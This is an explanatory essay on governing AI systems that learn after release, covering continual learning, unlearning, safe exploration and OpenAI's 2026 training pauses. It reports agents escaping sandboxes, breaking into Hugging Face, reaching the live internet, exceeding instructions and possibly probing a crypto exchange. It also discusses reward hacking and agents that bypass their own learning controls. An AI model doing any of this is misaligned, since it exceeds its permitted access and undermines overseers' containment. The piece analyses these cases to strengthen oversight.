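# Governing AI systems that gather their own data and keep learning after release

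## How AI systems gather their own data and change after release

A chatbot or coding assistant is built around a neural network, a very large web of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a number called a weight, and together the weights determine what the network does with any input. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them a little at a time until the outputs become useful.

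Most AI systems stop learning before release, the point when people outside the development team first put them to real use. Developers train the network on an enormous body of text, then on examples and human ratings so that it follows instructions and declines harmful requests. They then freeze the model, so its weights no longer change, and testers examine it before release. When the model becomes outdated, the developer trains a new version and repeats the process.

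In *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) compare AI training to an assembly line where engineers collect and format the data for each stage. They write that models learn "essentially nothing" once deployed, and consider this a defect because the world keeps changing and producing cases that no training set contains. That's fair, but frozen weights also make safety easier to manage, because people use a model with exactly the same weights as the one that passed the tests. Freezing also protects the model from manipulation by users. *Teaching AI to learn*, a January 2026 article in the magazine Transformer, points out that praising a chatbot for a good answer doesn't change its weights, and that bad actors could easily turn a model racist if it updated on everyone's feedback.

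Some AI systems depart from the usual sequence because their own actions determine what data they learn from, and others because they change while people are using them. A system can do either without the other. A Go program can learn from millions of games against itself and then run without learning further, while a chatbot can receive new weights every month trained on text that human staff chose. Systems that do both are the hard cases for governance.

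### Systems that gather their own data

In reinforcement learning, a system's actions affect what data it learns from, unlike when a network learns from a fixed collection of text or pictures. The system acts, its surroundings respond, and it receives a reward, which is a score for how well it did. Training then makes high-scoring actions more likely. The training data, called experience, is the record of what the system did, what followed and what feedback it received. The system gets no data about actions it never tries, so it has to explore, which means trying actions whose results are uncertain.

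Jiang, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette (2022), in *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration*, argued that exploration, the search for new data to learn from, had become the main problem in AI. Methods for fitting a model to data had improved so much that the bottleneck had moved from "learning from data" to "learning what data to learn from". They reasoned that any fixed dataset is incomplete, because there is no end of facts about the world, and that it goes out of date. A simulator has the same faults, because it can only produce the situations its designers built into it. For example, exploring all of a simulated web will not prepare an assistant for a page design that someone invents next year. They concluded that a system meant to stay useful must keep looking for new data beyond any one dataset or simulator.

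There are two ways to get such data. People can collect it separately from the model, for example by gathering song lyrics when an assistant turns out to be weak on them. This is slow and costly, and the data carries the biases of whoever gathers it. The system can also learn from its own dealings with the world, which is cheaper but can reinforce its early choices even when better options exist. Jiang and colleagues give the example of an assistant that shops online. It finds good deals on Amazon, so it goes there more often, collects more data about Amazon's pages, gets better at using them and earns higher rewards there. Eventually it stops visiting other shops, even those with much better prices, and nothing in its data could reveal the mistake.

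The trap has an exact form. Write θ for the model's weights, D(θ) for the data that a model with those weights brings in, and L for the error that training reduces. The system is stuck at weights θ* when

θ* = the θ that minimises the average of L(Z, θ), with Z drawn from D(θ*).

The model produces data on which it is already the best available model, so retraining on that data gives the same model. To avoid this, Jiang and colleagues propose seeking out data on which the system does badly.

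The paper's claim about the bottleneck rests on argument rather than experiment, and developers have since made a lot of progress with fixed collections of text. The feedback loop is better supported, since it follows from the set-up and the paper cites recommendation and lending systems already caught in it. The proposed remedy raises a safety problem, because seeking data where a system does badly means having it do things it is bad at, and outside a simulator its mistakes may harm people. The paper itself gives expense and danger as reasons why most reinforcement learning takes place in simulation.

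Three years later, the reinforcement learning researchers Silver and Sutton (2025) went further in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They argue that human-made data is running out as a source of improvement in mathematics, coding and science, and that a system that imitates people cannot discover what people do not know. Their main example is AlphaProof, a mathematics system from Google DeepMind. It started with about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated a hundred million more by interacting with a formal proving system, which is software that checks whether each step is valid. AlphaProof became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

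Silver and Sutton expect future agents to operate in one long stream of experience instead of short separate chats, and to act through computers and instruments as well as words. Such agents might come to reason in ways that no human taught them. At present, a human rater typically judges an answer, such as a cake recipe, before anyone has acted on it. Silver and Sutton would prefer rewards based on measured consequences, such as feedback from the person who ate the cake or the heart rate of someone following a fitness plan.

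AlphaProof is close to the best case for this programme because its proof checker is reliable and a failed proof hurts nobody. A health assistant that learns from its users' heart rates has neither advantage. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier reinforcement learning did not extend from simulators to open-ended problems, and that agents acting alone for long periods leave people fewer chances to intervene and may be harder to interpret. They also see some safety benefits: a learning agent could notice that it is causing distress and adjust, people could correct a faulty reward gradually, and the time needed for real-world trials would slow any runaway self-improvement. This last argument works for drug trials but hardly at all for software, where an experiment may take seconds. Correcting a reward by trial and error also assumes that somebody notices the errors and that they are small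 enough to survive.

### What can change, and by what rule

An agent, in current usage, is an AI system that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as running code or searching the web. Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents*, divide one into four parts that can change:

- the weights of the underlying model;
- the memory, meaning stored text or data that the agent consults later, together with its standing instructions;
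- the tools, meaning the programs and outside services it can call on, including any it has written itself;
- the working procedure, meaning the order in which it does things and, where several agents cooperate, how they divide the job.

In the narrow sense, an AI system learns only when its weights change, but other changes to the system can matter just as much to the people it affects. Wang (2026) observes in *What Makes an Agent Self-Evolving?* that an agent can get better at its job without a new model, for instance by learning to choose the right tool or to check that a task is finished.

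One rule covers all four. Call the whole system after j rounds Πⱼ. In the next round it does a task, leaving a record τⱼ of what it saw and did, and receives feedback rⱼ, which may be a score, an error message or a comment. Then

Πⱼ₊₁ = f(Πⱼ, τⱼ, rⱼ).

The system's next state is a function of its current state, what it did and the feedback it received. This function is the learning method, which designers choose. In the survey's formulation, they want the method that maximizes total performance over a series of tasks. Performance is a score that may include accuracy, speed or robustness, and it includes safety only if someone adds it.

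The rule also makes a system's behaviour depend on its history, so identical copies installed by two customers on the same day can differ by the end of the month.

An imaginary coding assistant's first task at a small software company is to fix a bug in how a program handles dates. It runs the usual test command, which fails because the company uses its own. An engineer types in the right command. The assistant saves one sentence about it in memory, and nothing else in the system changes.

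Next, the assistant has to rename a data field across forty files. Because of the note it saved in the previous round, it can run the tests straight away, and they show that it missed two files while editing by hand. It writes a small script that does such renaming automatically, and the tests pass. It keeps the script as a new tool, which it might never have built without the saved note.

The third job is an urgent repair late on a Friday. The full set of tests takes forty minutes, so the assistant runs only the quick ones, and the engineer approves the work almost at once. Such an approval would ordinarily count as good feedback, so the assistant revises its procedure to run quick tests by default and the full set only on request. One hurried approval has reduced testing without anyone at the company deciding to reduce it, and the next engineer to use the assistant may not know about the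 change.

So far, the weights have not changed. But if the assistant's developer gathers the approved work of thousands of customers and trains the next checkpoint, or saved version of the weights, on it, the habit of running short tests can spread from one company's procedure into a model that every customer shares. The same rule applies here, but it operates more slowly, and human engineers form part of f.

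Gao and colleagues call an agent "self-evolving" only if its changes come from its own experience, last beyond the current task and involve some learning that the agent starts itself. They describe full autonomy, with no human intervention, as an aspiration rather than the norm.

### Catastrophic forgetting

Changing a model's weights can damage skills it already has, a risk that adding a note does not carry. Suppose a network has learned French and its developer now trains it on Spanish alone. Each training step adjusts the weights to reduce errors on the Spanish examples, without measuring errors in French. Since many of the same weights serve both languages, the French gets worse. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. According to Transformer, they first saw it in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, it still affects large language models, and there is some evidence that it is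 worse in larger ones.

Safety training is subject to the same process. A model refuses to help build a bomb because earlier training adjusted its weights to produce that response, and those weights are in the same network as its knowledge of French or Python, with no separate part reserved for safe behavior. If a developer later trains the model only on programming tasks, no example rewards refusal, and the model can become less likely to refuse harmful requests even though every new example was harmless. Researchers have measured such losses.

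Developers have partial remedies. They can mix old training data in with the new, so that training again penalizes errors on the old material. The Transformer article describes this mixing, so its claim elsewhere that updating a model means retraining it on everything is too strong. Developers can also use low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. The article compares these to sticky notes in a cookbook, which are useful for small changes but can't turn it into a motorcycle manual. Removing the additional weights restores the original model exactly, but while they are in place they influence every answer, including answers to harmful requests.

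More ambitious designs give the network parts that learn at different speeds. Google's Titans keeps the core model frozen and runs a small memory module beside it, which updates its own weights whenever something surprising occurs. Its successor, Nested Learning, has fast layers that adapt immediately and slow layers that stay stable. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning (learning step by step over a system's life without retraining from scratch), was unimpressed and told the publication Transformer, "They're probably just making the model forget a little bit less." The model built on Nested Learning had at most 1.3 billion weights, which is tiny by current standards, and Google's tests did not cover whether it could learn new skills in real settings.

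Even if models could keep learning without forgetting anything, safety testing would still be a problem. At Davos in January 2026, the computer scientist Yejin Choi noted that a model that keeps learning after release breaks the basic rule against mixing training with testing, so earlier safety tests "may not be valid anymore". Those tests would still be accurate about the version they examined, but people would be using a different one.

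### What is in use in December 2026

No leading lab appears to have released a general model whose weights change while people use it. As late as 27 November, Downes (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, described large language models as normally trained and then frozen. Downes was commenting on a paper of the same name by Jiajun Fan and colleagues, who built a model that adjusts its own weights. They gave it a broken version to repair, which required working out which of 27 billion weights to alter, and performance after the repair improved with size. Downes thinks the paper could come to mark a turning point, though repairing a fault that researchers planted is still far from learning safely from the public.

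Other work remains at the research stage. Google Research's *The sleep framework* presents a new way for language models to retain knowledge as they keep learning. Sutton has co-founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience, according to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. Sholto Douglas, a prominent Anthropic researcher, predicted that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" during 2026. With a few weeks of the year left, no product from a leading lab has fulfilled that prediction, at least for learning that changes a model's weights.

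The systems people use fall short of that, but they still change. Developers replace general models in batches, freezing each new version before release. Assistants such as Claude store information from past chats in a separate database and retrieve it later, so they respond differently to a returning user even though their weights are the same for everyone. Some narrower products do retrain on live use. Jiang and colleagues already called this practice common in 2022, and the code editor Cursor now applies it to a language model. Automation World's *Deep Learning Software Upgrade* (2026) reports a continual learning feature from the company MVTec that lets image-recognition software adapt to changes on a production line.

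The quickest recent progress has come from memory. The research group Epoch AI tests whether models get better at Earthborne Rangers, a fairly obscure card-based board game, by playing it repeatedly and taking notes (*Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*). As of 1 July, they more or less did not, according to Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026). That changed within about five months. Ou, in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, reports that Google's Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Carbon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 are the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs.

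This evidence comes from only one game, but it lends some support to the AI researcher Nathan Lambert's argument that scaling up existing systems would produce something indistinguishable from human learning without any new method for updating weights. If Lambert is right, a rule that applies only when the weights change will miss much of what these systems learn in use.

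## Deciding whether a system should learn after release, and which parts may change

Anyone who runs an AI system has to decide first whether it should learn from use, and then which parts may change. The choice of part largely determines how easily people can correct a mistake. Restoring an earlier version of the whole system is simple if someone kept a copy. Removing one bad lesson while keeping the good ones is harder, especially when the lesson is in the weights rather than in stored text.

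### The options, from easiest to hardest to undo

The simplest choice is a frozen model with no memory. There is no later change to inspect or reverse, but the model repeats its mistakes until the developer replaces it, and it slowly goes out of date.

A system with a memory can keep notes on past conversations without changing its weights. Anyone with access, even a manager with no training in AI, can read the notes and delete a wrong one in seconds. Nathan Lambert argues in Interconnects' *What comes next with reinforcement learning* that such notes can achieve much of what continual learning is meant to do, because a chatbot that can look up an old correction need not repeat the error. But the notes accumulate, and in Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, Dan Biderman, co-founder of the start-up Engram, predicts that people will soon generate tens of millions of tokens (word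 fragments) a day, which will be expensive to search and will confuse models that reread them.

Engram instead trains a small set of added weights, called an adapter, on a team's documents and conversations. Biderman says a model trained this way can sometimes answer in 100 tokens a question that would take the best general models 100,000, though this is a founder's figure for favourable cases. Inspectors can't read an adapter as they would a note, so they have to test what it does. Removing the adapter reverses the change but also discards everything useful it learned.

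A developer can also update all the weights in batches. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* how the code editor Cursor does this with its coding model, Composer. Cursor collects billions of tokens from people's use of the current checkpoint, turns their reactions into rewards and adjusts all the weights. It then tests the new checkpoint and releases it if the results are good. The cycle takes about five hours. In a trial with live users, 2.28% more of Composer's edits stayed in the code and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Only the developer and anyone it gives access to can examine such an update closely. To reverse an update, the developer restores an earlier checkpoint and loses everything learned since.

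With continuous updating, the weights change while the system is in use, so by the time testers get their results, those results apply to an earlier version. The operator can still save copies and return to one, but has to work out which copy predates the fault, which is difficult when the damage was gradual and has no clear starting date.

### Deleting a memory and removing a lesson

If a customer asks a company to erase her address, and the address exists only in a system's external memory, deleting it can work very well. *Co-LMLM* (2026) presents a language model designed to keep its facts in such a memory. After researchers deleted the entries about some invented authors, a statistical test could not distinguish the model's answers about them from those of a model that had never had the facts. Deletion preserved the model's other abilities, whereas removing facts by further training reduced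 them.

Most agents aren't so tidy. As Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Truly Forget?*, point out, a private fact may pass from a conversation into a summary, a search index and a user profile, so deleting the original record leaves the copies. The agent may also look the fact up again with its tools. They therefore set two conditions for successful removal, where A is the agent before removal and A⁻ the agent afterwards:

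Rec(A⁻) ≤ ε₁ and Util(A) − Util(A⁻) ≤ ε₂.

Rec is the average success of the best permitted method of recovering the fact, whether by direct questions, through memory or with tools. Util is how useful the agent is on everything else, and the two ε's are limits that the tester sets. The second condition stops an agent from passing by refusing every question. In tests, two models with eight billion weights each were trained to remove facts about invented authors, and they then made up answers instead of declining. A company that erases an address this way may therefore give out a false one.

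Facts can also remain in the weights after a model stops repeating them. Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, trained a model to memorise the birth years, blood types, insurance numbers and postcodes of 400 imaginary people. They then used five standard methods to try to remove some of it. Such methods typically train the model to do worse on the facts it should forget, often with an added term that protects its performance on other material.

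After one of these treatments, the model usually produced nonsense when asked for a postcode. But a language model writes by ranking every possible next token, and the treatment had pushed the correct letters and digits to the bottom of the ranking. Hu and colleagues recovered up to 97% of the supposedly forgotten postcodes by considering only letters and digits and picking the least likely one each time. This requires the model's internal scores, which an ordinary chatbot user can't see but someone with a stolen or downloaded copy of the weights can. Retraining from scratch without the data would avoid the problem, but few developers could afford to do that for a large model. Information that someone may later have a right to erase therefore belongs in the system's memory rather than its weights, with a record of every copy.

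### One shared model or many separate ones

An operator also has to decide whose experience trains which model. In pooled learning, everyone's use trains one shared model, as with Composer. The alternative is a separate version for each person, team or company. Engram's other founder, Jessy Lin, imagines that "everybody has their own model", because much of what people want a model to learn is private and two companies may want the same task done differently. Separate versions also keep one customer's secrets and bad habits out of the models other customers use.

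Separate models for each company or person greatly increase the work of oversight, however. The number of new versions to check each day is the number of models multiplied by the daily updates to each. Composer, with one shared model updated every five hours, produces about five. Chan (2026), in *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, considers a case where every Fortune 500 company has its own model, updated every minute, which would produce 720,000 versions a day (500 × 1,440). In another of Chan's scenarios, half the world's adults each have an assistant that keeps learning about their lives, which means nearly three billion systems. Chan notes that current safety evaluations are too expensive to run continually.

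Separate versions made with adapters need little extra storage, each about as much as a short phone video, according to Transformer. Tests of the shared base model don't cover these versions. An overseer could test a sample and monitor the rest, but some faulty versions would go unnoticed for a while. A bad update to a pooled model reaches everyone within hours, though with so many users, somebody is likely to notice it. Lambert would prefer personal models that learn on the user's own computer. That would keep intimate data away from companies, but it would also put the models out of reach of most outside checks.

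### Whether freezing is safer

Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in the position paper *Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual*, argue that many systems built with reinforcement learning should never stop learning. Their argument has five steps:

1. A problem calls for continual learning if the best possible agents for it never stop learning.
2. Most real settings are too complex for an agent with limited memory, computing power and training to master. A program that has completely solved checkers can stop learning, but a system that matches drivers with passengers can't.
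3. The world keeps changing after release.
4. Many released systems still receive a reward, such as a completed ride or an accepted code suggestion.
5. An agent that falls short of the best possible performance and still receives a reward will do better by learning from it. In such settings, then, the best agents keep learning.

For the third step, they list four sources of change. The system's own actions can alter its surroundings, as when a recommendation service changes its users' tastes. Outside conditions change with the seasons, the market and wear on machinery. Goals change as owners revise their priorities and governments pass new rules. Finally, situations arise that never appeared in training, including rare disasters that the system may wrongly treat as impossible.

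I would not dispute much of this for a recommendation service or a taxi company.

The argument is weaker on who should decide when learning happens. Behdin and colleagues concede that periodic retraining is a legitimate way to keep learning. They object that people usually choose the time and direction of each update, although the agent might choose better.

Their main examples don't settle that dispute. Cursor Tab, a code-completion system that handles more than 400 million requests a day, made 21% fewer suggestions after this kind of training, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. But it learns in cycles of one and a half to two hours, which is a very fast schedule of batch updates. The ride company Lyft let its matching system learn from live results and gained more than $30 million a year in revenue. Before the global launch, it ran extensive experiments that alternated between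 policies, and its team wrote that "trusting an algorithm that can update itself is difficult". Nobody appears to have published a comparison of scheduled and continuous updates in the same real product.

Scheduled updates may be enough when performance falls slowly. If it falls by d points a day and an update every T days fully restores it, the average loss is dT/2. A robot arm that loses one point of accuracy a month will average half a point below its best with monthly updates and about 0.12 points below with weekly ones. Replacing weekly updates with continuous learning could recover only that 0.12. But a weekly update would come too late for a sudden change, such as thousands of people wanting a ride when a concert ends.

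Lambert describes a similar schedule for general models, in which the developer takes a checkpoint from a long training run, adds preference and safety training, and releases it. Because the safety training comes after the new learning, it may repair any damage.

Behdin and colleagues also claim that fixed policies "are not a viably safer alternative", since they either degrade unsafely or need human intervention, which has its own risks. This is a good argument against leaving a system frozen for years. But the paper never shows that human intervention is riskier than learning without it, so the argument is weak against freezing a system between tested updates. Behdin and colleagues also limit their case to rewards that can be trusted, and they advise operators to keep a fallback policy in case the learner misbehaves, for which a tested, frozen version is the natural choice.

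Yejin Choi's doubts are mainly about frozen models. At Davos, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Next Phase of Intelligence* (2026), Choi complained that models are trained once and then may or may not make mistakes in use, whereas a baby is in "deployment mode" from birth. The transcript also shows that Yoshua Bengio gave the warning about outdated safety tests, which Transformer attributed to Choi. Choi answered that she hoped an AI taught human norms and values from day one would build everything else on top of them. Bengio then asked about reward hacking, in which a system raises its reward in ways that defeat the reward's purpose. Choi replied that an AI should balance many values and leave unclear cases to people. That would be a good outcome, but no test yet shows how to achieve it.

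Lambert worries more about who owns the feedback loop. Social media feeds already learn from their users in real time, and a more capable system with access to private conversations could influence people far more strongly. Lambert would rather companies not offer continual learning to the public at all while their incentives stay as they are. In a later Interconnects post, Lambert favours better memory as a substitute. This makes the loop easier to inspect, but a company that holds years of private notes could still use them to influence the person they describe.

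### Keeping a stable part

Choi's hope depends on values staying fixed while knowledge changes. Chan asks whether engineers could build this division into a network by giving it a core module that doesn't change. The idea draws on the philosopher W. V. Quine, who pictured beliefs as a web in which experience readily changes those at the edge but rarely those at the centre, such as the rules of logic.

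One approach is to find the weight changes that affect safety and block them. An update to a model, ΔW, can be treated as a direction in a space with one dimension for every weight. If safety had its own directions, and P(ΔW) was the part of an update that lay along them, a developer could apply only

ΔW − P(ΔW).

If safety training relied on its own separate directions in a model's weights, developers could block changes along those directions and let the model keep learning without disturbing that training. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) tested whether such directions exist by comparing the main directions of updates that made models more harmful with those of helpful updates. The two sets overlapped strongly, which suggests that both kinds of training use directions that serve learning in general, so blocking them would block useful learning too. *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning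 via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026) cites further evidence of this overlap, both in the weights and in the network's internal activity. These findings concern simple, linear divisions. A more complicated division may exist, but nobody has shown one that could support a guarantee that safety training will stay intact.

Freezing the base model and training only an adapter doesn't guarantee safety, because the adapter still influences every answer. Stored memory can also make a frozen model unsafe, for example if it contains a note that a manager has already approved every request. Separating the frozen parts from the changeable ones offers even less protection if an agent can edit its own learning process. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) warns that such an agent may change or bypass the procedures meant to govern its learning.

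The stable part is safer outside the model that learns. Bengio proposes a separate predictor that estimates the chance of harm from each action an agent proposes and vetoes the action if that chance exceeds a threshold set by society. Chan thinks that classifiers running during use might still work for changing models, but says that nobody has applied them in that setting and that they are probably not enough. A fixed guard may also become outdated as the system it monitors changes. *SafeCoEvo* (2026) therefore lets the guard learn from each completed task, but people then have a second learning system to oversee.

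### A choice for two systems

A warehouse might use forty robots to pick up parcels. Their joints wear down and the packaging changes, so robots that stopped learning at release would gradually get worse. Scales and cameras can confirm whether the right parcel reached the right box, which makes the reward fairly reliable, but a mistake could injure someone.

The operator can handle wear and new packaging separately. Wear differs from robot to robot, so each robot has a few calibration numbers of its own, which adjust continuously within fixed limits. Engineers can read and reset these numbers. If a number reaches its limit, the robot stops for repair, so that further adjustment cannot mask a failing joint. New packaging affects all forty robots in the same way, so the operator trains one adapter on their pooled data and tests one new version each week before installing it, instead of forty.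 A separate controller limits speed and force, and the learning process cannot alter it.

A customer service agent at an electronics shop with 200,000 customers is less physically dangerous than the robots, but there is less reason to let its weights change. Prices and return rules can change overnight, and staff can update a document just as fast. Customer satisfaction is an unreliable reward, because needlessly generous refunds raise it. The conversations also contain personal details that customers may ask the shop to erase.

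The shop therefore freezes the model's weights and lets only the agent's memory change. Staff approve every shared note, so one customer's demand for a discount can't become a rule for everyone. Each customer has a separate file, and the software tracks the summaries and index entries made from it so staff can delete them all together. Staff can't read all 200,000 files, so the agent may store only a few kinds of information, such as preferred language and open orders. The payment software enforces the refund limit, whatever the notes contain. If the agent still can't diagnose faulty routers after several months of better notes, the shop can train an adapter on cases that staff have checked and stripped of personal details, and test it before customers use it.

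## Setting limits on what a system may do while it explores

Freezing part of a system limits what it can learn, but not what it does in order to learn. To find out from experience where an unfamiliar action leads, a system has to take it. For example, an agent that manages a company's files during its training might try a command it has never used and erase the only backup. The agent would learn what the command does, but the damage would occur months before there was a product to test.

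Such an accident is unlikely for one agent and almost certain in a large training run. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, 1% of them are unfamiliar, and one unfamiliar action in 1,000 does irreversible harm. The expected number of harms, meaning the average over many such agents, is

10,000 × 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.1.

A developer who trains one agent will probably see nothing go wrong. But developers usually run many copies at once, and 1,000 agents would cause 100 irreversible harms on average. Copies with the same weights also tend to make the same mistakes, so there may be no harm for weeks and then dozens of accidents in an afternoon.

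These figures are invented, and the rate of harm is very hard to measure. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 1,000, a developer would have to watch about 3,000 unfamiliar actions without an accident. If the true rate were one in 1,000, the developer should expect three accidents during those 3,000 actions.

### Protections, from simulation to spending limits

The safest place to explore is a simulation, where a mistake wastes only computing time. A simulated robot can drop a million parcels without breaking anything. But if a simulated database leaves out the customers who need their records, an agent can get the highest score for tidying the database by deleting those records.

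Agents that search the web need far more text than a simulator can generate, so engineers can save a large collection of pages in advance and direct all of the agents' requests to this offline copy. The agents can read pages and follow links, but they can't buy anything, post a comment or overload a server, because they never reach a live site. The copy goes out of date, and agents learn little from it about forms, logins and other interactive features.

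Once an agent has real tools, engineers can give it a list of permitted actions. This is much safer for exploration than a list of forbidden ones, because engineers can't forbid an action they haven't thought of. Each permission has to be narrow. In a case involving the US Securities and Exchange Commission, described in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026), OpenAI's agents found public information and then posted it elsewhere online, which went beyond their instructions. Permission to "use the web" would cover both steps, while permission to read web pages would cover only the first.

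Some useful actions are hard or impossible to undo, such as sending an email or paying a bill. Software can hold these until a person approves them. The 1,000 agents above would take 100,000 unfamiliar actions, and one person reviewing them all at a minute each would need about 1,700 hours. If the software sends the reviewer only the 2% that look irreversible, that falls to about 33 hours. But the software has to recognise an irreversible action before its result is known, and it will miss some.

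Limits on money and time cap the damage from mistakes that other safeguards don't prevent. An agent with a budget of $50 a day can't spend $5,000 before somebody notices. The group's total spending should also be limited, because 1,000 agents with $50 a day each can spend $50,000 a day. A time limit stops an agent from building on an early mistake for days, but it can't prevent a deletion that takes one second.

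Combining protections helps most when they fail for different reasons. Suppose three protections each miss one dangerous action in ten. If the misses are unrelated, one dangerous action in 1,000 gets past all three, and the expected harms across the 1,000 agents fall from 100 to 0.1. If all three depend on the same mistaken idea of what is dangerous, they miss the same actions, and the expected harms fall only to 10.

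### Why a limit on average harm allows rare disasters

Engineers can also build a limit into the learning itself. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the behaviour with the highest average reward. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a second score, called cost, for things the designers want to avoid. It then looks for behaviour that will

maximise E[R] while keeping E[C] ≤ d.

R is the total reward in one run of the task, C is the total cost, d is the limit, and E means the average over many runs. Designers could instead subtract the cost from the reward, but they would have to decide in advance how much reward makes up for one collision. If they set that amount too low, the system would learn to collide whenever doing so gained it more reward than the penalty took away.

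In the constrained form, training can adjust the price as it goes. A common method maximises

E[R] − λ(E[C] − d),

where λ is the price of one unit of cost. Whenever the average cost is above d, training raises λ, and harmful behaviour becomes less attractive. When the cost is comfortably below d, λ falls again. Since λ goes up only after costs have occurred, the system may break the limit many times before it learns to keep it. In a simulator this hardly matters, but outside one, those early violations are real accidents.

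Even a system that stays within the limit may be dangerous, because the limit applies to an average. Suppose a warehouse allows each robot an average of $10 of damage per shift. One robot breaks a $10 scanner cover every shift. Another breaks nothing in 99,999 shifts and starts a million-dollar fire in the next one. Both average $10 per shift, so both meet the limit. If the second robot moves parcels slightly faster, training will select its behavior over the first robot's.

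A better constraint sets a separate limit for the worst cases. The designers could require that damage average no more than $1,000 across the worst 0.1% of shifts. The first robot still passes, because its average is $10. In 100,000 shifts by the second robot, the worst 0.1% is 100 shifts, and one of them has the fire, so the robot fails with an average of $10,000.

The calculation is easy here because the example gives the chance of a fire. If a fire happens once in 100,000 shifts, a real warehouse would need to run about 300,000 shifts to have a 95% chance of seeing even one. Engineers therefore can't rely on the learning process to prevent rare disasters. They have to make such disasters physically impossible or very difficult to cause, for example with a separate controller that cuts the power when a motor overheats.

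### OpenAI's pause in September 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing a security evaluation got out of their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also strengthened the isolation of its research systems and extended its monitoring. OpenAI announced these changes on 18 August.

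The next known failure came 33 days later, on 20 September. An agent in a search-based training task sent queries to a public chatbot, although engineers had meant its requests to go to a stored copy of the web (IANS, *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, 2026). In *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026), Kahn reasonably concluded that the August measures had been insufficient.

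OpenAI had written a safety case for this training, a structured argument, with evidence, about its risks. In the passage IANS quotes, OpenAI says the case assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was wrong, but monitoring did flag the behaviour within 15 minutes. A person began reviewing it three minutes later, but staff took about two and a half hours to stop the job. In August, OpenAI had told staff to pause the activity behind any top-priority alert unless they could show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. If this alert was top-priority, staff stopped the job about two hours late.

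OpenAI first stopped the affected run, then paused other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until 1 October. Condon reported that during the pause, OpenAI told the Associated Press it expected to have to "hit pause" again as AI develops.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out the lasting changes on 18 November, and 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) describes them in detail. OpenAI now trains its most capable models, known as frontier models, without any internet connection. A sandbox restricts the files and tools that each task can use, a virtual machine separates the task from the computer underneath, and a further boundary cuts the whole group of computers off from the internet. Teams of OpenAI's strongest models keep testing these barriers so that engineers can find the gaps first. If monitoring detects that a model has reached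 the internet, it alerts security staff and stops the job automatically.

A central system now carries out such stops. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes how this system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and also if the system itself goes down. Because the halt happens in the infrastructure that runs the models, researchers don't have to remember to build a stop function into each program.

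An agent that acts every ten seconds takes three or four actions in 35 seconds, but about 900 in two and a half hours. In September, though, most of the delay came before anyone gave the order to stop, and a faster switch would not have shortened that part. The automatic stop is therefore probably the more important change, provided the monitor detects the problem.

Most of what the public knows about the September incident comes from OpenAI. Kahn notes that OpenAI's report may not cover everything, since the research firm Transluce found signs that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, has also had trouble with containment. In July 2026, its agents affected people outside the exercise, although this happened during a test rather than training.

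### Oversight during training

Checks made only at release would have missed both of OpenAI's incidents. The September agent was still in training, and according to 日本時事新聞, the main model in the July break-in was a research model that OpenAI had no plans to release. Oversight of systems that explore therefore has to begin before the first training run in which they can affect anything outside a closed environment.

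The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* already went some way towards this. It required safeguards during development for any model that reached the Critical threshold, its highest level of dangerous capability, and before release for models at the lower High level. But somebody has to notice that a model has crossed the Critical threshold, and it may cross during training, between two tests. On 7 August, a month after the trouble with Hugging Face began, OpenAI decided that its coming Astra models might have Critical hacking abilities.

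A requirement that applies to every large run avoids that problem. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the September pause, argues that developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It admits that such documents can't yet be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants. They can still be useful if they list their assumptions, because an overseer can check each one and stop the run when one fails. If nobody had written down the assumption that the model could not reach the internet, staff might have treated the September queries as a minor bug.

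日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI gives three reasons for being stricter in research than after release. First, the models haven't finished their safety training and reviews. Second, researchers sometimes use far larger groups of agents than the public does, such as the 10,000 that worked on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Third, training involves huge numbers of actions that no one checks individually. The second reason is strong on its own, because at the invented rates above, 10,000 agents would cause 1,000 irreversible harms.

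A developer that checks its own training has a conflict of interest, since every pause delays its next model. On 22 September, OpenAI offered to let outside groups assess its models during training and evaluation as well as before launch. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*, points out that OpenAI named no partner, gave no start date and set no terms of access. Ten days earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised evaluators desks, badges, laptops and the right to publish. Under the new offer, they might come into the offices for the most sensitive work.

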